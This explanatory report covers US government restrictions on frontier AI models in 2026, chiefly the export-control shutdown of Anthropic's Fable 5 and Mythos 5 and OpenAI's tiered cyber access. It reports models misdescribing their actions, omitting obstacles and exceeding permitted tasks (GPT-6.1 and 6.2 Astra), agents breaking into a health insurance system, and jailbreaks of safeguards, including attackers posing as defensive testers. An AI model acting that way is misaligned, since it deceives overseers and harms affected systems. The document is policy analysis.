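# Government restrictions on access to AI models: how labs respond and whether the restrictions fit the risk

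## What does a government restrict when it limits access to an AI model?

An AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of weights, a very large set of numbers, and software that uses them to turn a request into an answer. A government that limits access to a model usually does so by putting pressure on the lab, the company that develops the model and serves it to users, rather than by restricting the weights themselves. The lab then changes who may send requests, which model answers them or what the answers contain. In June 2026 the US government did this to two leading American labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, two weeks apart. European lawmakers and officials in US states were already pressing labs in other ways. The measures differ in legal force, and even more in how well they separate people who would do harm with a model from people who would not.

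### Hosted models and open weights

Most of the dispute concerns frontier models. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank critical of the Trump administration, defines these in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A model can therefore fall behind the frontier when rivals release better ones. The Center puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. Other American companies, and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are also building frontier models.

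Most leading American models are hosted, meaning they run on computers that belong to the lab or a cloud company. Users send every request to those computers over the internet, so the lab can cut off access at any moment. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) warn in *Sovereign by necessity?* that users abroad can lose access within days and without notice, even in countries allied with the United States.

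With an open-weight model, the lab instead publishes the weights, and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Kimi K3, for example, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), far more than a laptop can hold. Users without suitable machines can rent time on somebody else's copy. The lab does not see the requests sent to these copies and cannot cut anyone off. A government can forbid the lab to distribute more copies, but it has no practical way to recall the existing ones.

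US policy follows this technical divide. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the White House's framework for reviewing advanced models before release covers only closed models, whose weights the lab keeps private, and the White House disclaims any restriction on open models after release. The government therefore pays the closest attention to the models that are easiest to withdraw, which are not necessarily the hardest to control.

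### From request to answer

A programmer who maintains open-source software might find a flaw in it that would let an outsider take over a server. She might then ask a hosted model to repair the flaw and to write a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw) so she can test whether the repair holds. Anthropic's help pages describe what would happen to her request.

Limits on access begin with the user's account. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that some users must show a government-issued photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie, and it gives legal obligations as one of the reasons. Organisations supply a legal name, an address and a registration number. Anthropic's listed grounds for a ban also include creating an account from an unsupported location and use by people under 18. These checks may not establish a user's nationality, because a driver's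 licence is enough to pass and usually does not state it.

Our programmer next has to choose a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes how the company launched one underlying model under two names in June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the public with the full set of safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations with some safeguards lifted. A safeguard here is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help, and a scheme that gives vetted users a less restricted model is a trusted-access programme. Our programmer would start with Fable 5.

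A safety classifier then checks her request. This smaller AI system blocks requests and answers that it identifies as potentially harmful. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* states that classifiers check every request on Fable 5 and 5.1, along with everything else the model reads, including files and search results. A passage in her code could therefore trigger a block even if her own message is innocuous. The list of blocked activities includes building exploits. Anthropic also warns users to expect frequent interruptions during routine security work, although that work is not on the list.

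When a request to Fable is blocked, a weaker model usually takes over. For requests about hacking techniques, that model is Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that biology requests are handled the same way because the weaker model has less of the dangerous ability and so can give a malicious user less help. Opus also has its own classifiers. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* separates uses that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, from high-risk work that also has legitimate purposes. The programmer's exploit belongs to the second category, but a classifier may still block it.

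If a request passes the classifier, the main model may still refuse it because it was trained to. A lab can update the classifier separately, as Anthropic did for biology in August 2026, but a trained refusal is part of the main model's weights, so changing it takes further training.

When the reply arrives, the programmer sees a notice if Opus wrote it. She will probably get her repair, perhaps from the weaker model, but probably not an exploit. For more access, she can apply to the scheme described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The lowest tier is open to individual open-source maintainers and covers checking whether a flaw is real. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days. Developing offensive tools requires a higher tier, which is open only to organisations. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for the top tier, which covers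 attack tests on systems such as power grids.

A mandate can act at every point on this path.

| Point on the path | What a government can demand | What the programmer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Account and location | Exclusion of a nationality, country or age group; proof of identity | No access, or access only after showing documents |
| Choice of model | A delay before wide release; early access for approved users only | An older or weaker model answers |
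| Safety classifier | Blocks on more topics, or on fewer | More or fewer interruptions |
| Trained refusal | New limits on what the model will do, or removal of old ones | The model declines, or stops declining |
| Reply | Rules on the content of answers; record-keeping | A different answer, or a stored copy of it |

How precisely a restriction can target misuse depends on where it is applied. A rule about accounts takes effect before anyone has seen the request, so it treats fixing a vulnerability and exploiting one alike. A classifier can assess the request but may have little information about the person making it. Anthropic has begun to combine the two approaches. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions that the lab is factoring "account trust signals" into its safeguards. When someone runs an open-weight model on her own machine, the only safeguard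 left is the model's training to refuse, and further training can remove that too.

### How binding is the pressure?

The most direct restriction is a legal order, which names a company, takes effect at once and carries penalties. The main example is the US Commerce Department's letter of June 12, 2026, which barred all foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called it the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

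A general law is just as binding, but it applies to every company in its scope and gives them notice. The main example is the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2, 2025, it has required labs that offer general-purpose models in the EU to, among other things, document their models and pass information to the businesses that build on them (Wang, *Final Authority in AI Governance*, 2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) contrasts such laws with the American practice of intervening company by company, with few published standards. Without published criteria, a lab can hardly prepare for an order as it can for a law.

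A condition in a government contract binds only a lab that wants the sale, and it can push the lab to restrict its model less. US agencies have sought the right to use AI for all "lawful government purposes", according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. When Anthropic insisted on limits, the Department of Defense designated the lab a supply-chain risk. That label can put off other customers too, and the contract term then works like a penalty rather than an ordinary commercial risk.

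A government can also restrict access through a request backed by a threat. Americans call this jawboning, which *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (Lakier, 2026) describes as informal pressure on private companies to do what officials cannot, or would rather not, compel. Lakier's older example is President Kennedy, whose critics accused him of threatening antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to hold down steel prices. The AI example is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released to a small group of partners on June 26, 2026 because the government had asked it to.

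Officially, labs comply with that request by choice. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and later disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models. The Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier served as an implicit threat to every other lab. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the voluntary programme as an involuntary licensing regime in practice. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, written before either episode, offers a different explanation, that large labs gain from a partnership with the White House because it helps them keep out competitors.

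The timing gives the first reading only circumstantial support, and the two motives can easily coexist. Outsiders have little other evidence. The government had still not published its framework by mid-October, as Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*.

The threat of a lawsuit is the least binding of all, since a company does not have to comply unless a court orders it to. It can still work, because defending a lawsuit costs money and the verdict is uncertain. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* (2025) covers a state official who threatened legal action over chatbots' answers. Two legal experts told the newsletter that the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *NRA v. Vullo* put the companies in a strong legal position. Lakier reads that ruling as banning any use of threats or promises to suppress speech, however mild or ineffective. The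 ruling protects only speech, though, and a chatbot's opinion of a president is much more clearly speech than a model's ability to break into a network.

### What a lab can do

A lab under any of these pressures has seven responses open to it, and it can combine them:

- withdraw the model from everyone;
- delay its release;
- exclude a group of users;
- verify users' identity;
- tighten the safeguards;
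- loosen them;
- contest the demand, in public or in court.

How a lab responds to a restriction depends partly on the systems it already has. In its letter, the Commerce Department demanded that Anthropic exclude foreign users. Anthropic could not quickly tell them from domestic ones, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A lab that had already verified its users' nationality could have blocked only the foreign users, but it would have had to collect passports even from people who used the models for routine tasks.

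A lab can comply with a restriction while contesting it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it would obey the order but disputed the grounds for it. It also challenged the supply-chain designation in court, and EFF, a digital-rights group, reports that Anthropic won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

### Targeting and its two errors

Targeting is how closely the people and uses that a restriction blocks match those that cause the risk. It can fail in two ways. The restriction can miss dangerous users, and it can block harmless ones. For a safeguard that judges single requests, both errors have a rate:

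- miss rate = dangerous requests that get through ÷ all dangerous requests
- false-positive rate = harmless requests blocked ÷ all harmless requests

The harm can be serious when safeguards fail to catch misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators convinced the lab's coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing, and the agent then carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The deception worked because attackers and defenders ask a model for many of the same things.

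A stricter safeguard blocks more honest people, and when attackers are rare, most of the requests it blocks can be harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the blocked requests are harmless.

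Real error rates are harder to find. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure measures neither error rate, because it counts correct and mistaken blocks together and omits harmful requests that the safeguards missed.

A restriction can be justified even if a large share of the conversations it blocks are harmless, because one successful attack on a hospital may do more damage than thousands of interrupted conversations. But some of the blocked users are defenders, like the programmer whose server went unrepaired, and blocking them leaves in place vulnerabilities that attackers use.

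A dangerous user can also get around a restriction on one model by switching to another. How much this matters depends on what the other model can do. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers ran Kimi K3 through a simulated 32-step break-in. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models with their safeguards switched off, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. An attacker who lost access to an unrestricted American model in July 2026 and switched to Kimi K3 would have lost a good deal of capability, but far from all of it.

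## What do labs restrict without being ordered to?

Anthropic and OpenAI were already keeping their most powerful hacking tools from ordinary users before the US government intervened in June 2026. The effect of a mandate is therefore only the difference between what a lab did under it and what the lab would have done anyway. If a classifier on Fable 5 blocks our programmer's exploit, the government may have had no part in that decision.

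### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws, and kept it from the public. It gave access to the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing widely used software. These included Apple and Nvidia, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software would also get the model. Anthropic did not plan to release the Preview more widely, but hoped to release models of the same class once it had better safeguards.

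The partners used the model to search their own code. By early June the first 50 or so had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, as Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The lab then invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It looked for organisations where an attack on their code could cause a catastrophe. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

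No known order required any of this, but Anthropic did work with the US government, as well as its partners and the security industry, for several weeks before expanding the programme.

Careful selection keeps the risk of misuse low but leaves out most defenders. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and two hundred partners are at most about one in a thousand of them.

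### One model under two names

In the same announcement, dated June 2, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, nobody else had either. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public and said the safeguards were ready. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the lab had moved, from a handful of approved organisations to a public version in less than three months.

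Part of the explanation is that Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this "safety margin" was much larger than in any earlier launch. In the month before launch, the lab also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

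The tests before launch mainly measured how well the safeguards resist attack. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do something its safeguards should have blocked, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. That result is reassuring about attackers, but it doesn't show how often the safeguards block harmless requests (the false-positive rate).

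Mythos 5, the less restricted version, went to Glasswing partners. Diane Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, called the split the "best product choice for users" in an interview quoted in Jacobs's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*.

Some of Fable 5's limits had little to do with hackers. One classifier was meant to detect large-scale distillation, which is training another model on Claude's answers. A separate measure made Fable less useful to anyone it identified as building a rival frontier model, without telling them, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Users of both Fable and Mythos also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, whereas paying users of earlier models could opt out. Anthropic wanted the data to detect new kinds of attack and reduce false positives.

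Anthropic later eased the restrictions. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. If that is right, a large share of the earlier blocks did not stop anyone dangerous.

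### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI instead released its general model, GPT-5.5, widely and then relaxed the safeguards for people it had vetted, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on May 7, sets out three levels of access and illustrates them with a request much like our programmer's.

When a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in a common web framework, OpenAI's response depends on the user's access level. At the default level, its system flags the chat, or the model offers something safer, such as a tool that checks whether a server runs a vulnerable version. A user with Trusted Access gets the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but the model declines to run the exploit against a live address. At the third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber builds that attack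 too. OpenAI reserved this model for specialised work such as penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Its restriction in May therefore limited who could use a model that refused less but had largely the same ability as the public one, whereas Anthropic in April was withholding an ability that the public did not have. The Fable and Mythos split brought Anthropic close to OpenAI's design. AppSec Santa (2026), a security site, quotes a TechCrunch headline about OpenAI restricting its own cyber model after criticising Anthropic for limiting Mythos.

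Vetting does not guarantee much extra help. In August OpenAI divided the programme, by then under the name Daybreak, into a Blue tier for most defenders and a Red tier for advanced work. It also tested how often its models completed requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting past a login. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* gives the results:

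| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95% |

Joining the Blue tier made almost no difference on these tasks. The test did not cover the work the tier is meant for, such as reviewing code and checking repairs.

Individual applicants still need a paid plan, identity verification and a physical security key to get in, and they must be at least 18, according to the OpenAI help pages. OpenAI excludes some regions. It has also removed some Blue users because of a fault in its verification process, and asked them to apply again with no promise of approval.

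### The baseline before and after June

On June 11, the day before the Commerce Department's letter, the public could use both Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and the default safeguards on both blocked requests for working exploits. About 200 organisations belonged to Project Glasswing, and a smaller set of OpenAI's vetted users had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. These conditions are the baseline for measuring the June order.

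It is harder to establish a baseline for later months, because the labs now made every release decision knowing that the government might step in. GPT-5.6 began as a limited preview at the government's request. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra on its own initiative. In August it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September 1 it had concluded that the model met that threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that this meant Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

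OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It then let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work at first, and warned other users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to security.

The table compares the two labs' arrangements in November 2026 with those for Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's open-weight model. The entries for GPT-6.2 Astra draw on Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), and those for GPT-6 Cyber draw on International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

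| Model | Who may use it | What its safeguards block | Identity check | Weights published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.2 | The public | Penetration testing, exploit writing, most biology research | Photo ID for some users | No |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 | Approved organisations; Claude Enterprise customers through a code-scanning product | Less than Fable's | Vetting of organisations that apply for direct access | No |
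| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu; outside developers | High-risk security requests, under stricter limits than before | Required for Daybreak | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure | Approval of the organisation; approved networks by default | No |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Anyone with enough computing power | Only what the model has learned to refuse | None on a downloaded copy | Yes |

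The American labs' restrictions differ mostly in detail, but Moonshot's approach is fundamentally different because it publishes its models' weights. OpenAI admits that its stricter limits make GPT-6.2 Astra less useful than GPT-6 Astra, even for security work that the rules permit.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

All of these tiers are based on the assumption that the danger comes from the user. In September 2026, however, OpenAI stopped a release because of how the model itself behaved. The lab had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, as Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). It sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond the task it had permission to carry out, and checking customers' passports would not have helped with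 either problem.

The fault was partly a side effect of making the model more persistent. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new model gave up less easily on difficult tasks, but it could also continue without asking permission and use outside tools when that was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence and restraint.

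No known government order required OpenAI's reported decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but the lab was under political pressure. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* recounts that OpenAI's agents had broken into Australia's public health insurance system, and that Florida's attorney general had asked a state court to stop the lab from training new models without independent oversight. The petition concerned training, so it would not by itself have blocked the release.

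OpenAI later cited the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) as an example of pacing its releases to meet its safety standards. Outsiders cannot easily tell how high those standards are. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after the cancellation. Infobae, citing the model's safety documentation, reports that Astra more often left out obstacles it had met when describing its work. That resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1, and OpenAI was still investigating the cause.

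### Why labs restrict themselves

A lab that turns users away usually gives up revenue. Its reasons for doing so affect whether the restriction would last without government pressure. Labs cite safety, but they may also want to avoid lawsuits, protect their reputations, conserve scarce computing power, prevent copying or keep regulators away.

A shortage of computing power explains some limits, but not the central one, which is that the public got Fable 5 and not Mythos 5. The two are the same model at the same price, so a shortage cannot be the reason. It does explain why Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and charge for it separately until it had more capacity. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that users on OpenAI's free and cheapest plans did not get the model, and a shortage may be the reason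 there too.

Labs clearly adopted their measures against distillation and rival model-building because they fear being copied. That fear explains Project Glasswing poorly, since Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, is a partner.

Liability is much harder to separate from safety, because a lab that feared only lawsuits would probably build much the same access programme as one that feared only cyberattacks. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's vetting to banks' checks on their customers, and finds it unclear whether the lab wants legal protection or is genuinely concerned about harm. OpenAI requires legal attestations from Daybreak users, which might deter an attacker and would also be useful in court.

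Concern for reputation can lead a lab to withhold a model or to release it early. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also made commercial sense, because business customers have little use for an agent that misreports its work. But being early brings prestige. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that Anthropic released Fable 5 partly because it wanted to be first to market with such a model.

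The best evidence for a safety motive would be a restriction that seriously hurt a lab's business and brought it no other benefit. OpenAI says that pausing its most advanced training put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), but outsiders cannot measure the loss. OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about when caution was necessary. When OpenAI announced a pause in some of its model work in August, Anthropic had just insisted that its own measures were good enough for it to carry on, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. Both labs were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave them reasons both to appear responsible and to keep releasing products.

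Neither lab has simply tried to avoid regulation. On June 30 Anthropic called for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier labs. OpenAI has promised to develop voluntary standards with other labs "with or without government support", and its leaders argue that common standards would spare cautious companies a competitive disadvantage. That argument implies that self-restraint is hard to sustain, because a lab that holds back alone loses customers to one that does not, whatever its motive.

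### Does talk of danger invite control?

Anthropic's critics can argue that it brought the June order on itself, because a company that describes its product as a potential weapon should expect the government to treat it as one. In April, Anthropic said publicly that Mythos was too risky to release, and the warning alarmed policymakers, according to Financial Express' *What is Claude Fable 5?*. Engadget goes further and credits Project Glasswing with prompting the White House to rethink its policy on AI regulation.

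The reply is that models can hack whether or not a lab advertises it. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and Glasswing gave defenders time to repair their software before then. Defenders could not have used that time if Anthropic had kept quiet.

OpenAI's experience also suggests that milder language does little to protect a lab from government restrictions. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described the model as better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks, and placed it below the lab's critical threshold. The government asked for a limited release anyway. But Anthropic's warnings had been public for more than two months by then, so the case cannot show how officials would have treated GPT‑5.6 without any such warnings.

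## How did the US cut off Anthropic's models, and on what authority?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and by Friday night it had taken both offline for every customer worldwide. The US Commerce Department had sent it a private letter that used export-control law against a service most customers reach over the internet. The public got Fable 5 back on July 1. Officials and Anthropic have given conflicting accounts of why the letter was needed, and many lawyers doubt that the law allowed it.

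### From release to recall

Relations between Anthropic and the government were strained before Fable 5 was released. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to receive the earlier Mythos model. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. It also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said that the lab had quickly cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked.

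A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved its deployment, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards with prompts, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy raised the problem on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models, but the order that followed named only Anthropic's.

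On Friday the administration asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. A source familiar with the lab said Anthropic got 90 minutes and no earlier warning. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and set no end date for the requirement. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had removed both models. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

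Negotiations took two weeks to produce a result. Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by the following Tuesday the talks had stalled. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei kept his distance to reduce friction. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which left Fable 5 under the ban but let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

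On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a product ends up with a hostile user. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Anthropic had restored it to a set of US organisations and was still working with the government on access for its other Glasswing partners, so officials still influenced who got the model even though a licence was no longer required.

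Exactly what satisfied them is not clear. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the bypass and promised government testers earlier access to future models. Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had spent the time ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

### Why a ban on foreigners removed the models for everyone

American users also lost access to the models, although the order did not mention them. This was partly because the term "foreign person" is broad. It covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any organisation incorporated outside the United States, wherever they are.

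The letter also covered deemed exports. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. If our programmer were a Canadian citizen working in Ohio on a visa, an answer from Fable 5 would count as an export to Canada under the order, even if neither her request nor the answer left the country.

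Anthropic therefore needed to know each user's nationality, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Its identity checks might not reveal nationality, and it had no reliable way to find out in real time.

Business customers posed a harder problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests come from software rather than from someone logged in to Claude. A company may have built the model into a sales platform, an internal tool or an autonomous agent, and the lab may know which company is paying but not who is using the software. One Canadian engineer on an American team would have put the company's whole account in doubt.

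Anthropic could have applied for licences. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, it would have had to file applications through the Commerce Department's online portal. That procedure suits an exporter with a known buyer, but Anthropic had, by its own account, deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

With more time, Anthropic might have reopened the model to customers who could prove that all their users were American. It seems to have prepared for something like this. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality.

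Lutnick may have wanted a complete shutdown. According to a reporter's post reproduced in Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Amodei told Lutnick on Friday, "This means we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The request earlier that day to fix or withdraw the models supports this reading. Export law gave the department power only over foreigners' access, but Anthropic could not apply the rule to foreigners alone, so Americans lost access too.

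### The dispute over the bypass

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's version that weekend. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak in Fable 5, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official told Fox Business that the lab had not taken the request seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). According to the same report, Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the underlying model's full hacking abilities.

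Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday night, described a much smaller problem. The lab wrote that it had seen the technique used to find a few minor flaws, all of them already known. It had received only verbal evidence from the government. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and demanded that Anthropic take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

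These accounts of Friday are partly compatible. Sacks complained that Anthropic would neither fix nor withdraw the model. Anthropic's side denies refusing a fix, but the model was still online when the letter arrived. The lab may well have been willing to repair the bypass but unwilling to take the model down in the meantime because of a phone call. The two sides may also have meant different things by "fix". According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could get around, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods.

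The severity of the bypass matters more. After two weeks of work with Amazon and the government, Anthropic reported that the researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. The June 12 statement had not mentioned the exploit code.

The lab then gave the same tasks to other models:

| Task from the Amazon report | Models that Anthropic says could do it |
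|---|---|
| Identify the same vulnerabilities | Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and many others weaker than Fable 5 |
| Produce the single exploit demonstration | Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

Haiku is the smallest of these Claude models, so the demonstration cannot have required much skill. If the results are right, someone who used the bypass for these tasks could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had only worked on requests within Fable 5's safety margin, which are probably harmless.

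The tests compare only what the Amazon researchers obtained after bypassing the safeguards, not everything the technique might have produced with more attempts. Settling the matter would require applying the same technique to harder targets and seeing whether Fable 5 then did things that weaker models could not. Anthropic says that the bypass exposed none of Mythos's distinctive abilities, and that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government has not published a competing analysis. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He did not describe what the evaluation found.

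On the evidence made public, the bypass was minor, but that does not fully answer the government's case, because the two sides were also applying different tests. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, separates two theories of when to control a model. Under an incremental-risk theory, a government controls a model if it lets an adversary do something that existing tools do not. Under a capability-based theory, a dangerous ability is reason enough, whatever else is available. Anthropic's tests are relevant only to the incremental-risk theory. Hoefer takes the capability-based theory seriously because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, but he warns that almost every frontier model has some ability that officials could call sensitive.

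Officials did not stick to either theory. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they did not exceed the level Mythos had reached. That argument would justify acting only if the bypass gave people access to the abilities Mythos adds. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official gave a different reason, saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. A new classifier would not have made those systems more secure.

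Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The outlet could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company, and that it bars use of its products from within China. Users could get around that ban by hiding their location, but a single report of a suspicion is not enough to conclude that the group used the jailbreak.

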